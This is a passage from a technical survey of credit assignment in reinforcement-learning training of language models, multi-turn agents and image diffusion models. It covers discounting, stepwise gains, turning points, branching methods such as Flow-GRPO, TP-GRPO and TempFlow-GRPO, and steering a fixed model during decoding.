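In Rashid and colleagues' counterexample, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability. The plain average is 0. The formula gives 1.7 at $\alpha = 10$ and 5.3 at $\alpha = 1$, and it approaches 6 as $\alpha$ shrinks. A small $\alpha$ favours openings with excellent endings, provided the rollouts contain some. The exponential puts nearly all the weight on the best few samples, and when the number of rollouts is limited, the estimate is too low on average.

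### Picking the highest estimate

Each of several estimates can be unbiased while the largest of them is not, because the winner is partly the best step and partly the luckiest:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat Q_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_i\big]$$

Suppose a decoder compares ten candidate steps by sampling four completions from each, and every candidate has a true success rate of 0.5. The highest of the ten scores then averages 0.86. Choosing that candidate does no harm, since all ten are equally good, but its score greatly overestimates its value. The error compounds if a search procedure uses the highest score as the value of the preceding state, then picks the highest of those values too. Scoring the chosen candidate again with fresh completions removes the bias but requires more sampling.

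Thresholds have the same problem. Several methods look for "critical tokens", those whose replacement changes the success rate by at least some threshold, such as 0.5. If a solution succeeds half the time and replacing a token makes no difference, four completions each for the original and the replacement will still give an estimated effect of at least 0.5, in either direction, 29% of the time. With sixteen completions each, this falls to 0.7%. Since most tokens in an answer matter little, a set chosen using four completions each could consist largely of tokens selected by chance.

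### Restarting from text

Feeding the same text back into a language model does not restore its exact earlier state. The serving software recomputes the stored intermediate results in different batches, and the rounding errors depend on the batching.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how credit estimates change when text is re-fed to the model instead of generation resuming from stored results. The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 40 school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model's top two candidates were close, Matteson sampled four completions with the original token and four with the runner-up, and took the difference in success rate as the credit. The experiment ran three times with the same random seeds, with two identical runs that resumed from the stored results and one that re-fed the text.

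Re-feeding changed the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) in 33.8% of cases, and the exact repeat changed it in 15.1%, excluding tokens with zero credit in all three runs. Most of these changes were to or from zero. Reversals between positive and negative made up only 3.9% and 1.1% of cases, respectively. The average shift from re-feeding was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A near-zero average makes sense because when a rounding difference changes one sampled token, the rest of the completion changes too, which is much like drawing a new completion. Re-feeding therefore probably doesn't bias VinePPO's value estimates, which average over many completions.

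The set of tokens selected as critical, however, varied between runs. With a threshold of 0.5, the tokens chosen after re-feeding and those chosen after resuming had an overlap of 0.68, where 1 means identical sets. Even an exact repeat gave an overlap of only 0.84. With sixteen completions, the overlaps rose to 0.90 and 0.96. When Matteson switched to numerical routines whose rounding doesn't depend on batching, all three runs agreed on all 395 tokens, so rounding caused all the differences.

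The problem is worse for agents that act on the outside world, because the text may not record everything that matters. Zhang proves this with an example in which an agent presses one of two buttons, a hidden setting determines which one, and the agent succeeds every time. Two worlds fit these records equally well. In one, button 1 always works and button 0 fails half the time, and in the other the buttons swap roles. The credit for pressing button 1 is +0.5 in the first world and −0.5 in the second. No amount of recorded text is enough to tell which is right, so finding out requires restoring the hidden setting and pressing both buttons.

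### Shortcut completions

Completing an image many times from each state takes a lot of computation, so many methods instead score either the predicted clean image or one completion from a noise-free sampler. Neither score necessarily equals the average reward over random completions. For example, if a half-denoised image is equally likely to end up all black or all white, the predicted clean image is the average of the two, a mid-grey, and its reward may differ from the average of their rewards.

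| What the reward model prefers | True average reward | Score of the grey prediction | Score of one noise-free completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white, not grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

The value estimated from the predicted picture can be too high or too low, and it is right only when the reward is a linear function of the picture, as in the last row. The noise-free completion gives the wrong value in that row, and repeating it doesn't help, because a deterministic sampler always returns the same picture. Across many noisy images the errors would largely cancel, since such samplers produce black and white pictures in the right proportions. But each step's credit comes from comparing particular images, so a step that barely changes the odds of white can flip the noise-free completion from black to white and be credited with a gain of 1.

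Kang and colleagues illustrate the first error with points drawn from nine clusters in a grid, where predictions made early in denoising often landed far from every cluster. They address it with a consistency model, a network trained to jump from any noisy image straight to the end point of the noise-free sampler. In their image tests, replacing the consistency model with the one-jump prediction lowered the final aesthetic score from 7.87 to 7.10. They describe the consistency model as a more accurate estimate of the average clean image. Strictly, an accurate one-jump prediction already is that average, while the consistency model gives one realistic outcome. Reward models score realistic images more reliably, which may well explain the improvement.

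### What a discount factor changes

When $\gamma$ is below 1, rollouts still give unbiased estimates of the discounted value. Any bias is relative to an aim that weights early and late rewards equally. In the example of steps A and B, where the later reward comes one step afterwards, the preferred step changes from A to B as $\gamma$ rises past 0.5. If the later reward comes $n$ steps afterwards, the change happens where $\gamma^n = 0.5$, at $\gamma \approx 0.933$ for ten steps and $\gamma \approx 0.993$ for a hundred. Over a hundred steps, even $\gamma = 0.99$ leads to choosing A, which is the wrong choice if both rewards should count equally.

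With a terminal reward $R$, step $t$ of $T$ receives $\gamma^{T-t}R$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a step receives 37% of the reward if it is 100 steps before the end and 0.004% if it is 1,000 steps before. For the first token of a 23,000-token answer to receive half the reward, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99997.

One consequence is that short answers gain over long ones. If a short way of answering succeeds with probability $p_1$ after $T_1$ tokens and a long one with probability $p_2$ after $T_2$, the discounted objective prefers the short one whenever

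$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} > \gamma^{\,T_2 - T_1}$$

If one way of finishing is 100 tokens shorter than another and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shorter one has a higher expected discounted return even if it succeeds only 37% as often. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, it has to succeed at least 99% as often.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, turn this pressure to use. For $\gamma$ close to 1, they show that the discounted objective of a policy is approximately

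$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

where $p$ is its success rate and $L$ is the average length of its successful answers. Accuracy comes first and length only breaks ties, so among equally accurate policies the shortest wins. They prove that for any finite set of policies some range of $\gamma$ just below 1 has this property, but how narrow the range is depends on the problem. In a toy case in the same paper, one policy always succeeds, in three or four steps, and a hasty one stops after two and succeeds with some lower probability. If the careful policy takes three and four steps equally often and the hasty one succeeds 90% of the time, the hasty one wins whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.93. The error in the approximation also grows with the square of the maximum length, so a discount that is harmless at 100 tokens may not be at 10,000.

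Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens, so that discounting would not encourage the model to shorten the final answer or neglect its formatting. Training with GRPO gave substantially shorter responses on GSM8K and MATH at about the same accuracy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes discounting as a largely unexplored way to control length.

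### Fixed-length denoising

An image model takes the same number of steps for every picture, so discounting can't favour short outputs. Whether it does anything at all depends on how the training method scales the credit. Suppose the method standardises credit separately at each step, subtracting the group's mean at step $t$ and dividing by its standard deviation there. Every image $i$ has the same factor at that step, so it cancels:

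$$\frac{\gamma^{T-t}R_i - \gamma^{T-t}\,\text{mean}(R)}{\gamma^{T-t}\,\text{std}(R)} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

When the only reward comes at the end, the discount cancels, so any $\gamma$ above zero gives the same training signal as $\gamma = 1$. With stepwise gains, $\gamma$ changes the relative weights of the gains in each return, not just their overall size.

If the method pools all the steps before standardising, the factor survives. Take two pictures with rewards 1 and 0.5, two denoising steps and $\gamma = 0.5$. Separate standardising gives +1 to both steps of the better picture and −1 to both steps of the worse one. Pooling gives this instead:

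| Picture | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | −0.23 | +1.61 |
| Reward 0.5 | −1.15 | −0.23 |

The better picture now gets a small penalty for its first step. The penalty doesn't bias the average gradient, because the pooled mean is a baseline, but it adds noise. The gap between the two pictures is twice as large at step 2 as at step 1, which is the intended effect of a discount of 0.5. Pooling is common for agents, whose runs vary in length. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts the return of each turn and then standardises the returns over all turns of all runs together.

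Kang and colleagues want the discount factor to affect the update. Their method, SQDF, doesn't standardise the credit, and it discounts because they think early denoising steps have little influence on the final picture. Other researchers assume the opposite. Step $t$ follows the gradient of $\gamma^{T-t}$ times the reward of the predicted picture, minus the penalty for leaving the base model. With 50 steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a weight of 0.006 and the last ten steps have 65% of the total weight.

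In Kang and colleagues' experiments, discounting limited over-optimisation of the aesthetic score. With $\gamma = 1$, training was slower at first but eventually reached a higher score, and the images matched their prompts less well and were much less varied. In a sweep over 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, larger values raised the score faster and further, but again reduced variety and the match to the prompt.

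SQDF discounts the reward but not the penalty, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the penalty is about 175 times as strong relative to the reward at the first step as at the last. This keeps the early steps close to the base model, which could by itself preserve variety. The discount may also help by reducing the influence of early predictions of the final picture, which are the least reliable. The ablation therefore doesn't show that early steps matter little.

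### Does a discounted return lose the order of events?

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, object to discounted terminal rewards for a different reason. VAPO is a variant of PPO that trains its critic on full Monte Carlo returns. They argue that with a single final reward, the return is just a power of $\gamma$ times $R$ and discards the order of events, so it can't be used to distinguish an efficient path to the answer from a meandering one.

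The complaint about efficiency holds at $\gamma = 1$ but not at $\gamma < 1$, where the meandering path has a lower return because it is longer. A terminal reward alone has no order to lose, and when there are intermediate rewards, the returns of all the steps together determine every reward, since $r_t = G_t - \gamma G_{t+1}$. Assigning credit to single steps still requires comparing the values of successive states.

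Shao and Cheng's argument about those comparisons is stronger. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, while a single wrong line can reduce a proof's chance of success to zero. A critic that smooths over such a drop attributes part of it to neighbouring steps, even if its training targets are unbiased. Their analysis is theoretical and includes no experiment measuring how often this happens.

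### Discounting in multi-turn agents

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of $\gamma$, using agents that work through a task over many turns, each consisting of a model response and a tool call. The agents were trained on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone-style apps where automatic checks determine whether a task is complete. The ProCredit method reruns the checks after every turn. A turn's reward is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and a completed task earns a further 1 at the end. The paper compares training with undiscounted turn returns and with $\gamma = 0.95$, both for its own method and for GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns taken from the same state of progress and normally uses 0.95. The figures are percentages of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

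| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 1 | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| 9 billion | 78.2 | 68.2 | 75.3 | 69.8 |
| 35 billion | 78.7 | 65.1 | 74.4 | 57.0 |

Discounting lowers scores only slightly with the smallest model but by more than 13 points with the largest. ProCredit's scores also varied more from run to run when discounted, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points at 35 billion parameters, compared with 0.9 undiscounted. At the two larger sizes, though, both methods' scores fell by more than the standard deviation of their runs.

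Ma and colleagues explain the loss with what they call a length tax. Inserting one extra turn that changes nothing, such as a query, delays every later reward by one turn. This lowers the return of each earlier turn by $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value of those rewards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the reduction is 5% for each extra turn, whether the turn was idle or gathered information that the agent needed.

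Discounting favored shorter attempts in the training data. In groups where every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92–94% of cases. When Ma and colleagues recomputed the credit for the same attempts at $\gamma = 1$, the share fell to 5–16%. The models learned to take fewer turns. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 31.2 turns to 24.1, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Its success rate on easy tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 88.6%. Ma and colleagues' statement that easy tasks hardly suffered holds for the smallest model but not for this one.

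Part of the damage may come from a mismatch within ProCredit, which adds an undiscounted credit for the whole attempt to the credit for each turn. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the two credits favor different goals. Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. The scores at 9 and 35 billion parameters were 73.6 and 74.3, between those of the two versions.

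*Back to the Definition* (2026) reports a milder pattern with another method. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.99 increased the score from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. However, on WebShop $\gamma = 0.95$ scored lower than $\gamma = 0.9$, and the sweep did not include $\gamma = 1$.

Discounting can help when the aim is shorter runs. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a number from 1 to 50, with a hint of "larger" or "smaller" after each guess. The best strategy is binary search, which needs at most six guesses. At $\gamma = 1$ the return doesn't reward finding the number sooner, and lower values of $\gamma$ moved the model towards binary search. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual way of applying GRPO to agents treats the whole interaction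 as one action, which fixes $\gamma$ at 1. Researchers who use this method have instead limited the number of turns to get the same effect.

Much heavier discounting can also work when every turn produces something worth scoring. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write and repeatedly improve programs for graphics chips. Each turn's return is its own score plus the discounted scores of later turns. With eight turns, $\gamma = 0.4$ scaled better than 0.8, although the first attempts were worse at 0.4. If all eight programs score about the same, the first turn's own score makes up 60% of its return at 0.4 but only 24% at 0.8, where the rest comes from the seven rewrites.

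## Immediate gain against long-term return in training image generators

Image generators allow a cleaner comparison of short-sighted and long-term credit than agents do, because a low $\gamma$ changes only the credit and cannot shorten a denoising run. Several groups have made this comparison on the same open model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with Flow-GRPO, which treats all steps alike, as the baseline.

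### Uniform credit in Flow-GRPO

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended GRPO from text models to flow-matching models. For each prompt, the model generates 24 images, with fresh noise at every step so that they differ. A reward model or an automatic check scores the finished images. Each image's score is standardised within its group, and all ten of its denoising steps receive that same value as credit.

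Training generates each picture in ten steps, although the finished model uses 40. The ten-step pictures have blurred details and shifted colours, but they are adequate for GRPO, which only compares pictures within each group. Cutting the steps from 40 to ten made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Cutting them to five brought no consistent further gain.

The method's gains on three measures make uniform credit a strong baseline. The model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. The accuracy of written text in pictures rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The score from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures, rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

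Savani and colleagues object that crediting every step with the final score rewards mistakes. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later step repairs it, a good final score reinforces both steps. The harm would cancel out over enough samples, as it does for text, but getting enough samples is again the difficulty.

### The identity that links gains to the final reward

Let $u_t$ be the intermediate score of the state before step $t$, and let $u_{T+1} = R$ be the reward of the finished picture. The stepwise gain is $g_t = u_{t+1} - u_t$. When one adds up the gains from step $t$ to the end, every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

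$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} g_k = (u_{t+1} - u_t) + (u_{t+2} - u_{t+1}) + \dots + (R - u_T) = R - u_t$$

If the gains serve as rewards, with discount factor $\gamma$, collecting the terms for each score gives

$$G_t = \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k} + \gamma^{T-t}R}_{\text{weighted average of later scores}} \;-\; u_t$$

The weights on the later scores add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ all the weight falls on the score right after the step, and at $\gamma = 1$ it falls on the final reward.

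Take a picture that needs three steps, with scores of 0.5 before the first step and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 after the three steps. The gains are −0.1, +0.2 and +0.3, so the credit of the first step is

$$-0.1 + 0.2\gamma + 0.3\gamma^2$$

This is −0.1 at $\gamma = 0$, changes sign at $\gamma = 1/3$, and reaches +0.4 at $\gamma = 1$. The table gives the credits under several rules, before any comparison with the rest of the group. TP-GRPO, discussed below, switches between the two extremes.

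| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward for every step (Flow-GRPO) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Own gain, γ = 0 (Stepwise-Flow-GRPO) | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gains to the end, γ = 1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| TP-GRPO | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The rows for Flow-GRPO and $\gamma = 1$ differ only by $u_t$, a valid baseline, so the two rules have the same average gradient. Subtracting $u_t$, however, removes the luck of a good or bad start from the credit given to later steps.

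Going from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 0$ is a bigger change because it drops later gains that the step may have influenced. Dropping them is harmless if $u_t$ is the true value of the state, meaning the expected final reward. The gain then equals the step's advantage, since there are no intermediate rewards. Later gains would average zero whatever the step was, so including them would only add noise. If ten gains varied independently and equally, the first step's credit at $\gamma = 1$ would have about 3.2 times the standard deviation of its own gain.

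In practice, an intermediate state's score only imperfectly predicts how good the finished picture will be. Suppose a state has a true value of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, and a step leads to a state that scores 0.4 although the finished pictures average 0.8. The immediate gain is always 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, while the true advantage is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, so more sampling cannot correct the sign. At $\gamma = 1$ the credit is noisy but averages +0.3.

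The trade-off between immediate gain and long-term return is the same as in generalized advantage estimation, with the score in place of the critic and $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$. Both target the same final reward here, but they differ in how much they rely on the intermediate score.

### Training on gains alone

In Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, Savani and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$, so training credits each step only with its immediate gain. All pictures in a group start from the same noise, and the intermediate scores come from five-step predictions of the finished picture.

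Savani and colleagues compared this method with Flow-GRPO in four combinations of reward model and prompts. Reward rose faster in all four and ended higher in three. They report that the method needs two to three times fewer iterations and 20–40% less time overall, even though each iteration takes longer. They say generation takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, but in their own timings, the ratio is 1.8 with PickScore (24.4 seconds against 13.7) and 3.8 with another reward model, ImageReward (29.8 against 7.9).

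Most of the benefit in these runs was speed, and the finished pictures improved less. After training on PickScore, the model trained on gains scored 0.71 on the GenEval test and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68 when both used guidance, a setting that pushes pictures harder towards the prompt. Without guidance, both scored 0.60.

DenseGRPO uses a similar signal. According to Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, it scores a one-jump prediction before and after each step and adds more noise at steps with large gains. They report GenEval scores of 0.74 for DenseGRPO and 0.71 for Flow-GRPO.

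In the most relevant test, Savani and colleagues credited each step with its own gain plus the later gains, weighted by 0.95 per step, and found no significant improvement over using the immediate gain alone. Over ten steps, this weighting still counts the last gain at 63% when crediting the first step, so the variant is close to $\gamma = 1$. If the experiment worked as described, the result is good evidence that later gains add little. It would also mean that their method's advantage over Flow-GRPO came mostly from subtracting the score before each step, which introduces no bias.

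But the formula in their supplement does not match the description. They number states downwards, from $T$ for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. The printed sum for state $t$ runs over $t, t+1, \dots, T$, which are the current step and the steps before it. With the scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, summing current and later gains gives credits of 0.36, 0.485 and 0.3, whereas the printed formula gives −0.1, 0.105 and 0.4. The code may store the gains in the order of generation, in which case only the notation is wrong. If the code follows the formula, the experiment credited steps for improvements that had already happened and has no bearing on long-term credit.

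### Early steps set the layout

In a picture, broad shapes have much more power than fine details, while random noise has equal power at every scale. At noise share $\sigma$, the ratio of signal to noise for details of spatial frequency $f$ is

$$\text{SNR}(f,\sigma) = \left(\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\right)^2 \frac{1}{f^{\,a}}$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Suppose $a = 2$. Shapes at frequency 1 are as strong as the noise when $\sigma = 0.5$. Details ten times finer reach that point only when $\sigma$ has fallen to about 0.09. Early steps therefore fix the composition and late ones sharpen edges and textures. Savani and colleagues measured gains on 256 GenEval prompts and found the largest ones at the start.

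He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of single steps more directly in *TempFlow-GRPO*. They added noise at only one step, so any difference between the final scores had to come from that step. With 200 prompts and 24 pictures per prompt, PickScore varied most when they added noise at one of the first three steps and hardly at all when they added it near the end. At least for this model, these findings don't fit Kang and colleagues' assumption that early steps have little influence.

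Part of the pattern comes from the sampler, which adds more noise early. He and colleagues found that the variation in reward closely follows the amount of noise. Their measurements show how much each step matters under this sampler's noise schedule, and a different schedule could change the results. Savani and colleagues tried another schedule, which they described as adding the most noise at the start, but their formula gives zero noise at the first step.

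Standard training nevertheless pushes hardest on the late steps. The push for a Gaussian step is larger when its noise is smaller, because a small deviation is then more surprising. He and colleagues derive that the size of the push is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\,(1-\sigma)}{\sigma}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in the noise share during the step. For equal $\Delta$, a step at $\sigma = 0.1$ pushes nine times as hard as one at $\sigma = 0.9$, although the late step barely affects the picture. Their remedy is to multiply each step's update by the amount of noise the sampler adds there. The product is proportional to $\Delta$, so steps of equal size count equally.

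Savani and colleagues correct for this by standardising the gains with a single mean and standard deviation across all steps, which keeps early gains large and late gains small. When they standardised each step separately, training converged more slowly but reached about the same final reward. They also tried subtracting a running average of the gains at each step, and saw no significant improvement.

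### When greedy gains come with a guarantee

Savani and colleagues give a theoretical argument that maximising immediate gains is nearly optimal. The argument relies on submodularity, the mathematical version of diminishing returns. A score is monotone if an addition never lowers it, and submodular if the same addition helps less when more is already in place.

Suppose someone may pick $T$ items, starting from a score of 0, and the best possible selection scores $M$. At any point, adding all the items of the best selection to the current one would reach at least $M$. With diminishing returns, the separate contributions of those $T$ items add up to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them closes $1/T$ of it. The greedy rule picks an item at least as good. After $T$ picks, the gap is at most

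$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^T M$$

With ten picks, the greedy selection reaches at least 65% of the best score. The guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of picks $T$ grows. Savani and colleagues rely on a 2025 extension by Kveton and colleagues, who showed that policy gradients on stepwise gains can learn near-optimal greedy policies if the reward is monotone and submodular.

Savani and colleagues say they did not verify the condition for their rewards. They point out that gains shrink during denoising, which suggests a similar structure. This is weak support because submodularity compares the same addition made earlier and later, while a late denoising step is a different action from an early one. Scores also fall at some steps in their own plots, so they are not monotone. The theorem covers a simpler algorithm too, one that does not standardise credit or reuse samples from an older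 policy. Even if all the conditions held, a 63% guarantee would be of little use for comparing methods whose final scores differ by a few percent.

### Turning points

*Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, by Tong, Liu and colleagues, introduces TP-GRPO to credit delayed effects. The intermediate score $u_t$ is the reward of a noise-free completion from the current state. Within one image, most steps receive their own gain in this score, but a turning point receives $R - u_t$, the return at $\gamma = 1$.

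To find turning points, the method takes the overall change $R - u_1$ as the trend. Step $t$ is a turning point if all of these hold:

- the gain of the previous step went against the trend;
- the gain of step $t$ goes with the trend;
- the score also moves in that direction overall from before step $t$ to the end.

The rule also applies to falling scores, so a step that starts a decline is penalized for the whole decline. The first step has no predecessor, so it counts as a turning point if its gain is in the same direction as the trend. A stricter version also requires the score to keep moving in the same direction after the step, which ensures that the long-term credit is larger in magnitude than the gain.

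In the example with scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the trend is upwards. Step 1 lowers the score against the trend and keeps its gain of −0.1. Step 2 reverses the fall and receives $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. Step 3 receives its gain of 0.3, so the improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 is counted in both steps 2 and 3.

TP-GRPO chooses the horizon based on how the run ends, which biases the credit. Suppose the scores go 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and then, by pure chance, to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Step 2's credit should average 0.1 at either $\gamma$, since its gain is 0.1 and the later changes cancel on average. If the run ends at 0.8, step 2 is a turning point and gets 0.4. If it ends at 0.2, the trend is downwards and step 2 goes against it, so it keeps its gain of 0.1. The average is 0.25 because TP-GRPO includes the good luck that follows the step and leaves out the bad luck.

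Tong and colleagues limit the distortion by using equal numbers of positive and negative long-term credits in each batch. Turning points were also fairly rare, about four to six per batch of 36 samples, so most of the training signal consisted of immediate gains.

They ran all methods themselves with the same settings, so their comparison is the most direct available. The TempFlow-GRPO column covers only the branching part of that method.

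| Test | Before training | Flow-GRPO | TempFlow-GRPO, branching only | TP-GRPO | TP-GRPO, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.603 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Text in pictures | 0.455 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.965 |
| PickScore | 21.44 | 24.02 | 24.45 | 24.73 | 24.67 |

The GenEval scores are all close to the maximum of 1, so there is little difference between the methods on that test. PickScore has no such ceiling. Flow-GRPO raised it by 2.58 and TP-GRPO by 3.29. Without the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to reach the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached near step 2,300. Each TP-GRPO training step takes longer, because a ten-step picture needs up to 55 extra denoising steps for the completions, but TP-GRPO was still ahead after equal training time.

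Tong and colleagues show that combining immediate gains with turning points beats uniform credit. They did not report a run with immediate gains alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the long-term part.

Adding noise at only the first eight of the ten steps worked better than adding it at all ten, and was faster. With noise at only the first four, performance dropped sharply, which Tong and colleagues attribute to missing the turning points in later steps.

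### Branching and comparing final rewards

TempFlow-GRPO (He et al.) avoids intermediate scores. It runs the sampler without noise up to a chosen step, creates several branches there by adding different noise to each, and finishes each branch without noise. It credits each finished picture's reward only to the noisy step. It branches at every step in turn, with six branches from each of four starting noises, for a group of 24 as in Flow-GRPO.

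Under the identity, the immediate gain and the long-term return are the same for TempFlow-GRPO. No randomness is left after the branching step, so a noise-free completion gives the same picture from any later state. Scoring those states as TP-GRPO does would make every later gain zero, and $\gamma$ would make no difference. The branches also share the state before the step, so $u_t$ cancels when they are compared. Comparing final rewards therefore ranks the branches exactly as TP-GRPO's immediate gain would. TempFlow-GRPO differs from TP-GRPO in that it reaches the starting states without noise and directly compares several alternatives from each one.

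*Reward Score Matching* (2026) classifies TempFlow-GRPO as a lookahead estimate from several samples and relates it to vine sampling, a technique used in TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. VinePPO also branches from saved states, but it completes each branch randomly, so its estimate averages over the model's possible continuations. TempFlow-GRPO checks one noise-free ending per branch. That ending can misjudge a single state, as the grey-picture example showed, but people also run the finished model without noise.

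Branching takes many more denoising steps than Flow-GRPO. With ten steps and 24 branches at each, completing the branches takes $24 \times (9 + 8 + \dots + 0) = 1{,}080$ denoising steps. The four shared paths add 40, for a total of 1,120, compared with 240 for a Flow-GRPO group. Even so, He and colleagues report reaching a given PickScore in fewer GPU hours than Flow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues ran the released TempFlow-GRPO code at equal batch sizes and found their own method about 1.5 times as fast per epoch.

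Tree methods save computation by letting branches share their early steps. Liu, He and Li report that TreeGRPO, which compares branches from the same parent, made training 2.4 times as fast at the same quality. BranchGRPO reduced training time by 55% relative to DanceGRPO, which gives every step the final reward.

TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 on GenEval after 3,800 training steps, when Flow-GRPO was at 0.88. It passed 0.95 after about 2,000 steps, compared with 5,600 for Flow-GRPO. It improved PickScore by about 1.7% over Flow-GRPO, and by 1.0% over a version of Flow-GRPO that standardises rewards within each prompt.

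Better credit accounts for only part of this. He et al. tested the components on GenEval after 1,200 steps. Weighting the updates by noise gave the largest gain, raising the score from 0.82 to 0.92. This weighting corrects the imbalance between early and late updates, which is unrelated to whether credit is immediate or long-term. Branching added about 5 percentage points, and grouping pictures by starting noise added about 2. On PickScore, branching and weighting both helped.

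With the group fixed at 24 pictures, using more starting noises and fewer branches per noise helped early in training. Later, more branches per noise worked better, perhaps because the remaining improvements were smaller and needed more precise comparisons.

### Why Flow-GRPO's scores disagree

The papers report GenEval scores for Flow-GRPO from 0.60 to 0.967 on the same base model, because the training reward, training length and other settings differ. The 0.60 and 0.68 come from models that Savani and colleagues trained on PickScore. The scores below come from models trained on GenEval's own reward.

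Savani and colleagues give 0.72 for Flow-GRPO after 400 GPU hours, compared with 0.87 for their own method. They attribute the 0.72 to the original paper, but its tables don't include that number, so they may have read it from a training curve. Liu and colleagues report 0.95 at the end of training. He and colleagues list 0.88 after 3,800 steps and 0.95 after 5,600, so the score depends on when training stops.

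The 0.967 comes from the new run by Tong and colleagues. They used a KL penalty of 0.0004, a hundredth of the 0.04 in the original, so the model could move much further from its starting point. They also computed credit separately for each prompt, and in some cases used newer versions of the reward models. Their untrained model scored 0.603, compared with 0.63 in the original.

Savani's two figures differ by 0.15 and Tong's by 0.005, but Savani's describe progress within a limited budget, while Tong's describe models near the top of the scale. The gaps therefore don't mean that one method improves on Flow-GRPO thirty times as much as the other. Only differences within one study, under the same settings, measure the effect of how credit is assigned.

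### Scoring the noisy picture itself

All the methods above predict or finish the picture before they score it. *DRM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Step-GRPO, which scores the noisy picture directly. It samples several candidates for the next state from the current one and credits each with its score relative to the others. Since the candidates share a starting state, ranking them by score also ranks them by gain, and the method looks exactly one step ahead.

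Whether that is short-sighted depends on what the score measures. Zhang and colleagues build their reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium itself, without its last three layers, because a network that can remove noise can already interpret noisy pictures. They trained it on 1.4 million pairs of pictures with human preferences, adding noise to both pictures in each pair, so that it learned to predict from the noisy versions which clean picture people preferred. Its score is therefore a forecast of how well people will like the finished picture, much like a value.

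With this reward model, Step-GRPO needed 2.5 times fewer training steps than ordinary GRPO and reached a higher final reward. Both results use the reward model's score, which the training maximised, so they do not show whether people would prefer Step-GRPO's pictures.

On clean pictures, the reward model agreed with human choices between 64% and 82% of the time on four test sets. Zhang and colleagues note that these tests don't measure how well it judges noisy pictures. It probably has the most trouble with the first steps, where noise hides everything but the rough layout. Errors there would also do the most damage, because early steps have the most influence on the result. The model was trained on pairs of different pictures, while Step-GRPO uses it to compare candidates that come from the same state and may differ only slightly.

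## Steering a fixed model with return estimates while it samples

Training a model on return estimates changes its weights, so each new reward requires training again. Steering keeps the weights fixed and uses the estimates to choose among the model's possible next steps as it generates. Steering is more sensitive to errors in individual estimates because random errors average out over many samples in training, while a steered model acts on each estimate once, and a bad one can ruin the output.

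### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, steer text with the value of a prefix (the prompt and the text so far) when the base model writes the rest:

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[R \mid \text{prefix}]$$

A separate network, the prefix scorer, predicts it. The decoder then reweights each candidate token:

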